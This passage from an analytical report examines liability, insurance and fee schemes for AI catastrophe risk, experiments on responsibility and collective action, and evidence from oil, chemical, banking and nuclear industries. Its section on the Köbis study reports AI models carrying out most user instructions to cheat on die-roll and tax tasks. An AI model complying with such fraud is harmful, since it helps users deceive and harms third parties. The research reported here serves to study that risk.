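| Total | 10 | 7 |

These totals are the same as the costs to society when one developer decides whether to take the precaution, so the five developers now have the right incentive as a group, but not individually. A developer that skips the precaution saves $2 billion and adds only $1.5 billion to its own expected liability. It still gains $0.5 billion, while its rivals together lose $3.5 billion. Alder and Birch faced the same kind of dilemma.

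The rivals now have a financial reason to stop it. Friedman expects them to agree on safety practices, pay for outside audits and share tools for controlling AI systems. They might also set up a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done despite competing with one another. If this insurer charged careless members more than $0.5 billion extra, all five would take the precaution. Like Weil, Friedman would exempt such cooperation from competition law.

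Under Friedman's plan, rival AI companies would need to see what they were paying to prevent. A company might let an independent auditor examine its tests, but it would be reluctant to show them to a competitor. Rivals could also use safety agreements to slow a newcomer or to protect one another from outside scrutiny. The plan therefore works best with auditors who report to someone other than the companies.

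A common worry about insurance is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when others bear part of the loss. Friedman's main answer is that rivals should pay only after the responsible developer has used up all its assets. The developer would then have the same reason to be careful as it has now. If the rivals' duty to pay began at $100 billion instead, the precaution would reduce the developer's own expected liability by only $0.5 billion, rather than $1.5 billion.

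Friedman nevertheless sees reasons to start earlier in some cases. The failing company might be close to an important safety discovery, or a less careful competitor might buy its technology. The rule could then use a fixed sum or let a public body decide. To limit moral hazard, the rivals could lend the company the money. Friedman also points out that moral hazard already exists, since victims now bear whatever a developer can't pay. Moving this cost to other developers at least puts it on people who may be able to reduce it.

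The formula for dividing the cost is a weaker part of the plan. Computing power and revenue measure a company's size, not how careful it is, so a large, cautious developer might pay more than a small, reckless one. Trout similarly criticizes the fees that American nuclear operators paid for government coverage, which were based on a plant's maximum power output.

Five developers with $300 billion each could pay at most $1.5 trillion, less than a tenth of what COVID-19 cost the United States. They might have much less after a catastrophe, because governments could restrict AI, which would lower the value of every developer at once. The plan also takes effect only if a court first finds one of them liable, as Friedman acknowledges.

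### Compulsory insurance

An insurer that must pay for an accident has a reason to prevent it. Weil would require developers to buy more insurance as their models became more dangerous. A regulator would estimate the worst harm a model could do, and the developer could release the model only if it could find and afford insurance for that amount. Investors could instead put up enough money to cover the harm.

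An insurance requirement would help with overconfident developers. A company that thinks its model is perfectly safe isn't afraid of liability, but it would still have to persuade an insurer, which loses money if it underestimates the risk. The developer would also start paying for the risk when it released the model, whether or not an accident followed.

The difficulty is how much insurers can cover. Weil told Filan in 2024 that policies seemed to be limited to around $10 billion. American regulators value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules, so this would pay for about 1,000 deaths. In October 2025, Friedman still described commercial insurance for AI catastrophes as something that might become available.

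Suppose an insurer covers $10 billion of the $1 trillion catastrophe. With a 1% chance of a claim, a fair premium is $100 million. The $2 billion precaution would lower the premium by $50 million, far less than the precaution costs. With full cover, the precaution would lower the premium by $5 billion, but if no insurer offered full cover, requiring it would amount to banning the model's release.

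Weil proposes combining insurance with punitive damages. The starting presumption would be that companies can insure only fairly small harms. If a developer bought a $100 billion policy, ordinary damages would cover harm up to that amount, and punitive damages would address the risk of anything larger. This would give developers a reason to find out how much coverage the market can provide, but the largest risks would still be addressed only when a near miss led to punitive damages.

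### The state as insurer

Governments often pay for disasters that private insurers can't cover, and have formally backed insurance against terrorism and nuclear accidents. Trout argues that they already insure AI in practice, because no government could credibly promise to let an essential industry collapse or leave the victims of a disaster without help. Developers currently pay nothing for this protection.

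Under Trout's plan, anyone training a model with more than a certain amount of computing power, adjusted for improvements in algorithms, would have to pay the government a fee based on the model's risk. In return, the government would cover the developer's liability for a disaster. In the clinical-trial example, the fee for a 0.2% chance of $1 trillion in harm would be $2 billion, the same as Weil's punitive damages. But the developer would pay it before training, so the incentive would not depend on a near miss or on how much money the developer had left after a catastrophe.

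Government officials would estimate how bad each type of disaster would be, and a regular survey of experts, including the developers' own, would estimate its probability. To encourage honest answers, the survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which each expert gives an answer and also predicts how others will answer. Experts earn more for answers that prove more common than the group predicted. If experts predict on average that 15% of them will put a risk above 1%, but 30% do so, those 30% earn a bonus. People tend to think their own opinion is more common than others expect, so an honest answer usually has the best chance of earning the bonus.

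Developers would still have a reason to give low estimates, to keep their fees down. Trout suggests making the bonuses very large or ignoring a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. Most respondents would be independent experts, and the government would fine anyone who colluded.

The survey rewards experts for answering honestly, but their answers can still be wrong. Nobody can check an estimate of a disaster that has never happened, and if all the experts make the same mistake, the fee will reflect it. Trout accepts that the method needs more testing. Still, a survey would use the knowledge of many people and produce one published figure, which is probably better than waiting for two opposing experts to argue in front of a jury.

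It is less clear how much the fee would reward care. Trout recommends basing it on computing power, for example by asking experts how likely a model of a certain size is to cause a certain disaster. Two developers that trained models of the same size would then pay the same fee, even if only one took the $2 billion precaution. Trout criticizes the nuclear fees for the same fault. The plan needs fees that differ between developers, which Trout mentions but does not work out. Developers also need a reason to stay careful after training, once they have paid the fee and the state has taken over the liability.

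The government would spend some of the money on safety research by adding to developers' contributions. It would add most to projects with many supporters. Under quadratic financing, the usual formula for this, the government would add nothing to a project that received $4 million from one company, but would add $12 million if four companies gave $1 million each.

### Extinction, sudden harm and long chains of causes

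The proposals differ most in the cases that ordinary liability handles worst.

| | Extinction | Catastrophe without warning | No proximate cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punitive damages for near misses | Could charge for the risk after a smaller accident | No extra effect | No effect |
| Shared liability among rivals | No effect | Works up to what the industry can pay | No effect |
| Compulsory private insurance | No effect beyond smaller accidents | Works up to the limit of the policy | No effect |
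| State insurance with a fee | Could charge for the risk before training | Works if experts foresee the danger | Could work if the fee included indirect risks |

Human extinction would leave no rivals, insurers or victims, so only a charge made beforehand could have any effect. The proper size of that charge depends on how the law values the dead. In nearly every American state, relatives can sue for what they lose when someone dies, but nobody can sue for what the dead person lost. Weil notes that, taken literally, this rule would set the damages for a quick and painless extinction at zero, because no relatives would survive, and proposes that states change it.

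If each life is valued at $10 million, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of $80,000 trillion. A developer charged for a one-in-a-million chance of this loss would owe $80 billion, and a developer with $300 billion could not pay for a chance above about 1 in 270,000. In a 2023 survey that Friedman cites, the median AI expert estimated a 5% chance that AI causes an extinction-level event. If experts attributed even a ten-thousandth of that risk to one model, its developer would owe $400 billion. Charging for extinction risk would then have much the same effect as refusing permission to build the model, so a government that believed the estimate might as well refuse permission directly.

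The fee and compulsory insurance make developers pay in advance, which helps with a smaller catastrophe that comes without warning. But both rely on somebody recognising the danger, and an insurer or a panel of experts that had never seen a particular kind of failure might leave it out of the price.

Most of the proposals depend on a court holding the developer liable, so they fail where no court would find a proximate cause. In Weil's example of Meta and OpenAI, Meta owes no damages, so its rivals have nothing to cover for it, its insurer has no claim to pay, and there is no award to increase. A fee does not require a court to trace the harm. The government could ask experts how much a release was likely to speed up other developers and charge for that too, though this goes beyond Trout's plan and would be very hard to estimate.

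All of these proposals also depend on collecting money from the developer. Weil warns that companies may move to countries with weaker rules, and that courts may struggle to enforce a judgment against a foreign developer with few assets where the harm occurred. A treaty could require countries to enforce one another's judgments, but Weil doubts that the United States and China would agree to one. If governments took over the leading AI companies, liability would matter even less, because governments can often refuse to be sued and their officials respond more to political pressure than to damages.

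## Experiments and surveys on how people treat responsibility

Each appeal to responsibility assumes something about how people behave. Users have to feel answerable for what they ask an AI system to do, companies have to hold back even if they suspect their rivals won't, and juries and voters have to assign blame roughly correctly. Researchers have tested versions of these assumptions, mostly with students or online volunteers and small sums of money.

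### Asking a machine to cheat

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people are less honest when a machine acts for them. American volunteers saw ten rolls of a die on a screen and reported the results, earning one cent for each point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents and a report of ten sixes earned 60.

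In the first study, some of the 597 participants reported the rolls themselves. The rest used a simple program to report for them and instructed it in one of three ways.

| How people reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| They told the program which number to report for each roll | About 75% |
| They chose one of three sets of examples to train the program | About 50% |
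| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues think dishonesty is easier to live with when people can turn a dial towards profit and leave the program to work out how to cheat, rather than write rules that spell out the lie. In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to use the program. About half did, and their honesty followed the same pattern.

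The 15% figure probably overstates the effect. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so anyone who moved it even one notch counted as a partial cheat. But the main results also held when the researchers measured how much people inflated their rolls.

In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and an AI model. They said that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no clear difference between what they asked of humans and of machines. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%. Many human agents refused such instructions and reported the rolls honestly, even though the experimenters paid them to follow instructions.

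In a fourth study, which used a tax that went to the Red Cross, AI models obeyed about 60% of instructions to declare no income. Across the two tasks, human agents obeyed only about 25% to 40% of instructions to cheat fully. A flat ban on the particular kind of cheating, added to the end of the user's message, worked better than reminding the models that dishonesty is wrong, but a developer can hardly write such a ban for everything a user might ask.

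These models are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. Even so, the experiment identifies a safeguard that a company could lose by replacing staff with software. A manager who wants employees to commit fraud needs their cooperation, and some will refuse. An AI model will refuse reliably only if its developer has made it do so, which is a reason not to leave all the responsibility with users.

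A developer whose model refuses to cheat could lose customers to one whose model complies. In an additional study, people who could choose an agent based on its past reports preferred dishonest agents, and they were more likely to choose a fully dishonest agent if it was a machine.

The dial also creates a problem for the view that liability belongs to whoever commits the act. A user who asked only for profit can deny having asked for fraud. The law could still hold that user liable if it did not require proof of intent, but the user's conscience would be less likely to prevent the fraud.

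The percentages are unlikely to be the same in a company, because the most anyone could gain by lying about the die was 25 cents, whereas real fraud brings larger rewards and the risk of prison. But behaviour in die-roll tasks predicts some conduct outside the laboratory, including fare-dodging and deceptive selling. The difference between the methods of instruction is more likely to carry over than the rates, since a manager who sets a sales target and never asks how staff meet it has much the same excuse as someone who turns a dial.

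### When someone else will do it anyway

AI developers often say that if they stopped, someone else would build the technology. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested how people behave when they have this excuse. Participants in Bonn could either take €10 and have a real mouse gassed, or take nothing and let it live. Participants learned only afterwards that the mice were surplus laboratory animals that would all have died without the experiment.

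When 124 people each chose between taking money and letting one mouse live, 46.0% took the money. Another 128 people made the choice in groups of eight, each with eight mice, and all eight mice died if even one member took the money. In these groups, 58.6% of people took it, and every mouse died.

All the mice died mainly because saving them required all eight people in a group to refuse, and less because people behaved worse in groups. If people in groups had refused as often as people deciding alone (54% of the time), the chance of all eight refusing would still have been 0.54^8, or 0.7%. If 90% of people refused, the chance would be 43%. The same arithmetic applies when any one of several AI developers could cause a catastrophe.

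People did behave worse in groups, though, and their beliefs help to explain why. The less they expected their own choice to matter, the more often they took the money. Using a statistical model of these choices, Falk and colleagues estimate that only 8.9% of participants would have killed eight mice for €10 if the decision had been theirs alone. Some people refused on principle, since 17.9% of those who were certain that their choice would change nothing still turned down the money.

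A second experiment replaced the mice with donations to a charity for children with cancer. When people decided alone, 39.7% kept €10 for themselves instead of giving €15 to the charity. In groups of eight, where one selfish choice cancelled the whole group's donation of €120, 58.3% kept the money. When the groups learned the outcome and unexpectedly had to choose again, 70.8% kept the money, while the share among people deciding alone hardly changed. Participants had greatly overestimated the chance that their own choice would matter, and this mistake had led some of them to choose the donation the first time.

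Other groups chose one after another. In the first round, 43.3% of those who went first kept the money, about the same as people deciding alone. Once somebody had destroyed the donation, about 95% of those who followed kept the money too. In the second round, 76.7% of those who went first kept it. If AI companies behave this way, restraint by the leading company is valuable, but it may end when the company discovers that a rival has gone ahead.

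The excuse that someone else would do it anyway was better in these experiments than it is for AI developers. Once one person had taken the money, the mice would die, and a second person who took it did no further harm, whereas another company building dangerous AI usually adds to the risk. Falk and colleagues quote Andrew Fastow, the former finance chief of the energy company Enron, who went to prison for his part in hiding its losses. He said that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO", but added that this was no excuse.

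### Paying to avoid a shared disaster

People can avoid some disasters only if their combined efforts are large enough, and one person can make up for another who does too little. Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, designed a game of this kind. Six players received €40 each and could pay up to €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, they kept whatever they had left. If not, they lost all of it with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the version.

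A fair share was €20, which left each player with €20 if the group succeeded. At a 90% risk, each player would keep only €4 on average if nobody paid, so the group had a strong reason to succeed. But *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which repeated this version, reports that only about half of the original groups reached the target at that risk. At a 10% risk, players who paid nothing would keep €36 on average, so it made financial sense to gamble.

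Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested what happens when people don't know how much they must contribute to avoid a shared loss. They put 500 German students into groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each, and every chip contributed earned €0.05 for everyone in the group. If the group contributed too few chips, each player lost €15. Some groups knew that they needed exactly 150 chips. Others knew only the range from which the number would be randomly drawn at the end. Before contributing, players made pledges that nobody could enforce.

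| Chips needed | Groups certain to avoid the loss, out of 10 | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 | 18% |

Self-interest predicts the sharp drop between the second and third rows. An expensive chip costs a player €0.95 after the €0.05 it earns back. When the range is 145 to 155 and the group is already within it, one more chip cuts the chance of losing €15 by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50 to that player. When the range is 140 to 160, it cuts the chance by only 5 percentage points, which is worth €0.75, so the player is better off keeping the money. The other nine players would each gain €0.75 as well, but the player who pays has no financial reason to count that.

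AI companies know much less about where the danger lies than these students did. Nobody can say that a catastrophe becomes possible at a particular level of capability, or even give reliable odds. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* found that groups did especially badly when they did not know the odds. Barrett and Dannenberg report from earlier research that uncertainty about how bad a disaster would be does not have this effect. Disagreement about how close the danger is may therefore undermine cooperation on AI more than disagreement about how many people would die.

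A warning might help by reducing the uncertainty. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports an experiment in which 240 people in Australia played a version of Milinski's game in groups of six. Players lost 90% of their remaining money if their group missed the target. Some groups knew that the target was $120, and the rest knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups unexpectedly learned that the range was narrower.

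When the target was known, groups had a 90% chance of avoiding the loss on average, compared with 42% when it stayed uncertain. A warning that narrowed the range to $84–$156 did not help (38%). Narrowing it to $108–$132 clearly increased contributions in the second half of the game. The chance of avoiding the loss rose to 61%, but with only ten groups in each condition, that difference could be due to luck. Groups that received this more precise warning could have been certain of avoiding the loss if each player had paid $22 in total, but only two of the ten groups paid enough.

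This matters for proposals that rely on warning shots. An AI accident may alert everyone to a danger without showing how near it is. Nobody could tell from the July 2026 break-ins, for example, how much more capable AI agents can become before a break-in turns into a catastrophe. A vague warning could still lead to lawsuits or new laws, but Hurlstone's results give little reason to think it would make companies cooperate voluntarily.

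Some changes to the game help. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that groups did better when players could tell one another how they felt and what they expected, though people determined to contribute nothing ignored these messages. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that people behaved more prosocially when they delegated to artificial agents, which is nearly the opposite of what Köbis and colleagues found with dice. One possible reason is that cheating on a die roll always pays, whereas in Milinski's game everyone gains if the group succeeds. Whether using a machine makes people more or less responsible may therefore depend on the task.

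Governments can also change the incentives. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend enforcement such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol. In their game with a range of 140 to 160, a fine of just over €0.20 for each missing expensive chip would have made it worthwhile for a player to contribute, as long as the others contributed enough to bring the group within the range. A regulator can choose a cautious limit and fine companies that cross it, even without knowing exactly where disaster begins.

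The students played for a few euros and could neither sign a binding contract nor punish anyone who broke a pledge. AI companies have lawyers and long relationships with one another, and governments can enforce their agreements, all of which could make cooperation easier. But the companies also have far more money at stake, and their executives may lose their jobs if they fall behind. The experiments can't establish how often real companies would cooperate, but they give good reason to doubt that fear of a catastrophe is enough by itself, since groups often failed even when they knew how much they could lose and how much they had to pay to avoid it.

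### Blaming the driver or the car

Fear of blame makes companies careful only if people are willing to blame them. Awad, Levine and Bonnefon (2020) asked Americans to read about invented crashes in which a human and an automated system shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one made a mistake, people blamed that one more, whether human or machine. In other versions, both made mistakes. The main driver failed to avoid the pedestrian, and the second driver, whose job was to step in, did nothing. In those cases, people blamed the human more.

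In the first study, 786 online participants rated the human about 17 points higher than the machine on a 100-point scale that combined blame with causal responsibility. They seemed to judge the machine less harshly because a human was there. A machine that was the main driver scored 57 with a human backup and 68 with a machine backup, although it made the same mistake in both cases.

Awad and colleagues conclude that juries might be too lenient towards carmakers, and that national safety standards may be necessary. Their later studies weaken this conclusion. The gap fell to about 11 points when 375 people read the story as a realistic newspaper article, and to 2.6 points in a nationally representative YouGov sample of 2,000 people. In that sample the machine still scored about 66 out of 100, so people were far from excusing it. A gap this small is unlikely to change many verdicts, though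 jurors also hear evidence and arguments that could widen it.

People who read a neutral account therefore show little bias against the human. When the nearest human does become a moral crumple zone, it may be partly because of how others describe the accident. Awad and colleagues note that press coverage of the fatal 2018 Uber crash focused on how distracted the backup driver had been.

Participants gave similar scores whether the question was about the car or the company that designed it, so blaming a machine may be partly a way of blaming its maker. That would support the hope that public anger will discipline AI companies. But these stories had only two possible culprits and one victim, so they can't show whom people would blame for a harm with hundreds of contributors, or whether people would notice such a harm at all.

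Opinions about a general rule may also differ from judgments about a particular accident. Some of the voters in the poll that The Argument reported who wanted medical chatbots to meet professional standards might be more forgiving towards the company if they read about a patient who had ignored its warnings.

### Whether personal responsibility crowds out policy

Encouraging people and companies to act responsibly could do harm if it made the public less willing to support laws. In *Nudging out support for a carbon tax*, Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019) tested a version of this worry in six experiments, one of them with people involved in making policy. Support for a carbon tax was lower when participants also had the option of a nudge, a measure that steers people's choices without forcing them. The nudge was to enrol households in a green energy plan unless they opted out.

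The researchers suggest that the nudge gave people false hope of solving the problem cheaply. When they explained how little the nudge would achieve and made the tax seem less costly, support for the tax recovered and people still liked the nudge.

In *The i-frame and the s-frame*, Chater and Loewenstein (2022) contrast policies that try to improve individual behaviour with policies that change the rules and incentives people face. They argue that researchers, themselves included, have focused too much on individuals, and that this has suited companies that want to avoid regulation. One of their examples is the oil company BP, which helped popularise the personal carbon footprint. Critics reply that the two kinds of policy can support each other, because people who change their own habits may become more committed to the cause.

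Sparkman, Attari and Weber (2021) found evidence for that reply too in *Moderating spillover*. Drawing attention to people's own green behaviour rarely reduced their support for climate policy and sometimes increased it. The two findings are compatible, because Hagmann and colleagues offered people an alternative policy, while Sparkman and colleagues mostly asked them to think about their own behaviour. Crowding out therefore seems to be a possible but not automatic result of asking people to be responsible.

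For AI, the closest equivalent to the green energy nudge is a voluntary promise such as the White House accord. Voters who think the accord has dealt with the danger may see less need for a liability law, particularly if they expect the law to make AI products more expensive. The carbon tax experiments suggest that anyone who promotes a voluntary measure should be honest about how much of the risk it leaves in place. Companies that hope to avoid regulation have little reason to do this, so regulators and outside researchers may have to.

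## Evidence on liability and self-regulation from other dangerous industries

Students who play experimental games for a few euros may behave differently from companies with millions at stake. Dangerous industries provide evidence about real companies because legislatures and courts have sometimes changed who pays for harm at some firms but not others, which lets researchers compare the two groups.

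Four features of an industry affect how far its experience with liability and self-regulation applies to AI. The first is whether small accidents recur, which lets courts and insurers learn from them. The second is whether safe practices are known, so that outsiders can see which companies fall short. The third is whether harm can be traced to its source, so that victims know whom to sue. The fourth is the number of firms, because a few firms can watch one another more easily than thousands can.

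| Industry | Repeated small accidents | Known safe practice | Traceable harm | Few firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas oil and gas | Yes | Yes | Usually | No |
| Chemicals | Yes | Mostly | Often not, because pollution may appear years later | No |
| Banks in the 1870s | Yes, as bad loans | Mostly | Yes | No |
| Nuclear power | Yes, mostly minor faults | Yes | Yes for a large release, less so for one person's cancer | Yes |
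| Leading AI developers | Yes, but they may reveal little about a catastrophe | No | Sometimes | Yes |

### Oil companies that could not pay

An oil or gas well that has stopped producing can leak methane and pollute groundwater until someone plugs it. If its owner has gone bankrupt, it becomes an orphan well, and taxpayers usually pay to plug it. Many Texas drillers were so small that they had little to lose by leaving wells behind. In the late 1990s, three in five Texas drillers had annual revenue of about $250,000 or less.

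In 2001, Texas passed a law requiring every driller to post a bond, a guarantee that the state can claim if the driller doesn't clean up. Insurers set the price based on each driller's finances and safety record, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). Boomhower (2019) measured the law's effects in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*. The rule applied to each company when it renewed its yearly licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months, so companies could not choose to delay the bond, and those that already had one should otherwise have resembled those still waiting.

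Of the smallest fifth of drilling companies, 28.3% left the industry in the year of the change, compared with 16.5% the year before. About 7% of the largest fifth left in each of those years. The smallest 80% of companies also cut their output by about 5%, and most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records.

Boomhower found that companies leaving the industry abandoned 65% fewer wells for each lease they had operated. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 25%. Violations fell among small drillers but hardly changed among large ones, which suggests that the bond caused the drop, rather than something that affected the whole industry.

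Blowouts, which are uncontrolled escapes of oil or gas from a well, are the closest thing to a disaster in these data. Blowouts per active drilling rig fell by 69%, or by 51% when Boomhower used neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison. This result is less certain than the others because the blowout records do not reliably identify the company responsible. The bond was for cleaning up old wells, so such a large drop in accidents at new ones may also be surprising. One possible reason is that insurers charged careless drillers more or turned them away, and that these drillers tended to be careless about both cleanup and drilling.

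If so, much of the improvement came from removing bad companies rather than making them more careful, though the public benefits either way. Insurance can then help even when it covers only part of the harm, because the insurer still has a reason to check whom it insures.

A bond gives a company less reason to clean up if the amount does not keep up with cleanup costs. According to Oil & Gas Watch, a news site, Texas drillers who pay by the well post $2 for each foot of depth, but the state estimated the average plugging cost in 2024 at about $16 a foot. IEEFA, an energy research institute, reports that the orphan wells the state plugs are now 3,062 feet deep on average and cost $55,629 each. A driller would have posted about $6,100 for such a well and could save nearly $50,000 by abandoning it. The state's bill for plugging orphan wells has grown by an average of 22% a year since 2016.

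Texas legislators have since passed a bill that directly requires companies to plug any well that has been inactive for at least 15 years, and the state must start enforcing it in September 2027 (Texas Tribune, 2025).

Bonds could work in a similar way for AI products that cause frequent, limited harm. A small company that sells medical chatbots might have to show an insurer its error rates, and the worst companies might be unable to get cover. Catastrophes are harder to insure because insurers have no record of past losses from which to set a price. Plugging a well typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000, whereas estimates of the harm an advanced model might cause range from almost none to human extinction. In Texas, production could move to larger companies that were able to pay, but even the largest AI developer could not pay for a $1 trillion catastrophe.

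### Moving the danger to another company

A company that can pay for harm may still avoid paying by selling the source of the danger to a company that can't. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, examines whether this happens with American oil and gas wells. Their data, summarised in NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), cover hundreds of thousands of wells in four states from 1992 to 2023. About 8% of wells change hands in a typical year, and the less valuable ones tend to go to smaller companies.

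Five years after a sale, wells that had stopped producing were 5 percentage points less likely to be plugged than unsold wells. Wells that large companies sold to small ones were about 9 points less likely to be plugged than wells that large companies kept.

Some of these sales may benefit everyone. A small company with lower costs can keep an old well running profitably for longer, and wells sold to small companies were more likely to remain in production. But lower operating costs do not explain why the wells that had stopped producing stayed open. Companies may also have sold their worst wells, which would explain part of the difference. The pattern is still what we would expect if some sellers wanted to get rid of cleanup costs.

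A company can get much the same protection through a subsidiary, because the law usually treats the two as separate and does not hold the parent company liable for the subsidiary's debts. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, studied a court ruling that strengthened this protection. The ruling concerned Superfund, the American law that makes polluters pay to clean up toxic waste sites. Cleanup costs an average of $43 million for each site on the federal priority list, and some polluters cannot pay. The government claimed $4.8 billion from Lyondell Chemical, for example, but the company went bankrupt and the government recovered only a fraction.

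Until 1998, federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent company had to pay for an insolvent subsidiary's pollution. Seven of the eleven regional courts held parents liable fairly readily, for instance if they were involved in the subsidiary's daily business. The other four did so only in cases such as fraud. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court then adopted a narrow national rule that made a parent liable only if it had run the polluting site itself or had abused the legal separation between the companies.

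The ruling therefore gave new protection to parent companies with plants in seven regions and changed little in the other four. Akey and Appel compared plants in the two groups of regions between 1994 and 2003, controlling for each plant's parent company and the chemicals it used. In the five years after the ruling, plants in the seven regions increased the toxic waste they put into the ground by 5% to 9% relative to the others.

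They also made 15% to 17% fewer changes to their production processes to reduce pollution. Output and employment did not measurably change, so the extra pollution seems to have come from spending less on prevention rather than from producing more. Pollution rose mostly at financially weak subsidiaries, whose parents had gained most from the ruling. Plants without a parent company showed no increase, which makes it unlikely that something else in those regions caused the rise.

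The percentages are approximate because companies report their own emissions and about 85% of the entries show no ground pollution, which makes an average increase hard to measure. But pollution clearly rose, even though other federal rules on waste disposal stayed in force. Pollution from chemicals known to harm people increased about as much as pollution from the rest.

Companies may also choose their structure with liability in mind. Akey and Appel cite Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), who argue that the risk of very large claims encourages companies to split off dangerous stages of production into separate firms. The Strategic Management Society describes a study by Lee and Bansal of 7,400 businesses belonging to America's 67 largest chemical groups. Only 6% of their sites did heavily polluting work, and the worst polluters were mostly separated from the parent company by many layers of ownership.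 That fits the argument, but groups might also hold such sites in separate companies for tax reasons or because they bought them.

AI developers would find it hard to move the training of an advanced model to a small firm, because training costs too much, but they could more easily move the model's use. A developer might license a model to a company with few assets, which would run risky agents for customers and go bankrupt if an agent did serious damage. a16z's proposal to presume that users are liable would make this easier, since some of those users would be companies like this. Courts could discourage the arrangement by also holding the developer liable, particularly if it had kept control over the model or knew that the company could not pay for the damage.

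### Bankers with their own money at stake

Ramakrishnan proposes making directors personally liable after some AI catastrophes. The proposal assumes that directors, who may not worry much about losing a large company's money, would take more care if they could lose their own savings. Nineteenth-century banking provides a test of this assumption.

Before New England states changed their laws, a husband's creditors could generally take property his wife brought to the marriage. The new laws protected this property for couples who married after the laws took effect, so a banker who married under them had less to lose if his bank failed. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) studied New England banks between 1867 and 1880. Banks whose managers had married under the new laws borrowed more relative to their own capital, made more risky and fraudulent loans, and were slower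 to admit losses. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878.

Bankers who married later may have differed in other ways, such as being younger. But the effects were largest for bankers whose liability had fallen most, which age differences would not easily explain.

This is encouraging for Ramakrishnan's proposal, because personal liability can influence people even when their savings would cover only a small part of the harm. The managers of a judgment-proof company could therefore still fear personal losses. The effect would be weaker if the company bought liability insurance for its directors, as companies often do.

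Personal liability may work less well in AI for two other reasons. Bankers knew roughly what a reckless loan looked like, while an AI executive may believe that a dangerous model is safe. The rewards can also outweigh the threat of liability. Akey and Appel found that the increase in pollution came from companies whose executives gained most from swings in the share price, as people paid in stock options typically do. An executive whose options could be worth hundreds of millions if a model succeeds might accept some risk of losing their house.

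### The chemical industry's code of conduct

Chemical companies had a strong reason to improve their reputation after 1984, when a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A few years later, the industry's main American trade association required its members to adopt a code called Responsible Care, which covered pollution, accidents and relations with the public. In its early years, the code had no outside inspections and no serious penalties for members that ignored it.

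In 2000, the management scholars Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared the emissions of companies in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, with those of other chemical companies. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and seem to have improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because companies can join for the reputation and leave the effort to others.

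Later work by the economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger also found that membership was associated with more pollution, but with fewer accidents. One explanation is that an explosion injures a company's own workers and destroys its own equipment, while most of the harm from pollution falls on people outside the company. The code may have helped members prevent accidents, which was already in their interest.

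If AI companies behave the same way, their voluntary programmes should work best against failures that drive customers away, such as a model that deletes a user's files, and do less about risks that fall mainly on people who are not their customers. A company that neglects safety can hide less easily among a handful of leading AI developers than among hundreds of chemical companies. But outsiders could measure chemical emissions in pounds, using figures that companies had to report by law, whereas there is no comparable measure of how much a new model adds to the risk of a catastrophe.

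### Insuring a nuclear disaster

Nuclear power is the closest precedent for insuring an industry against catastrophe. When American companies began planning reactors in the 1950s, they feared claims that no insurer would cover. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited their liability and required them to buy insurance up to that limit.

The system now has two layers. Each large reactor site carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute up to roughly $160 million for each reactor it owns, even if it had no part in the accident. Together the layers provide about $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress would have to decide what else to do for the victims. The second layer makes rivals pay for one another's disasters, as Friedman proposes for AI companies.

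This system has had little testing in the United States. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, well within the first layer. Operators have never had to pay into the second layer. The payments show that the system can compensate people after a moderate accident, but not how well it would work after a large one.

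Trout sees the Price-Anderson Act as a precedent for AI, though one that needs changes. Trout would make AI developers strictly and exclusively liable for the largest risks, so that every claim went to the companies best able to prevent harm. Developers could then no longer shift the danger to a small firm. The government's insurance programme would either expire or gradually return more of the risk to developers as private companies became able to carry it, a feature also taken from Price-Anderson. Unlike the nuclear programme, which sets fees by plant size, the AI programme would set them by risk.

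Weil rejects the Price-Anderson Act as a model, arguing that it makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims. Weil wants liability to prevent catastrophes, which requires developers or their insurers to bear the cost of the worst outcomes, and a cap removes that cost. Governments could reasonably cap nuclear liability because regulators know how to make a power plant safe. Nobody knows how to do that for AI systems of any level of capability, so there is no set of rules to prevent the harms that capped liability would fail to deter.

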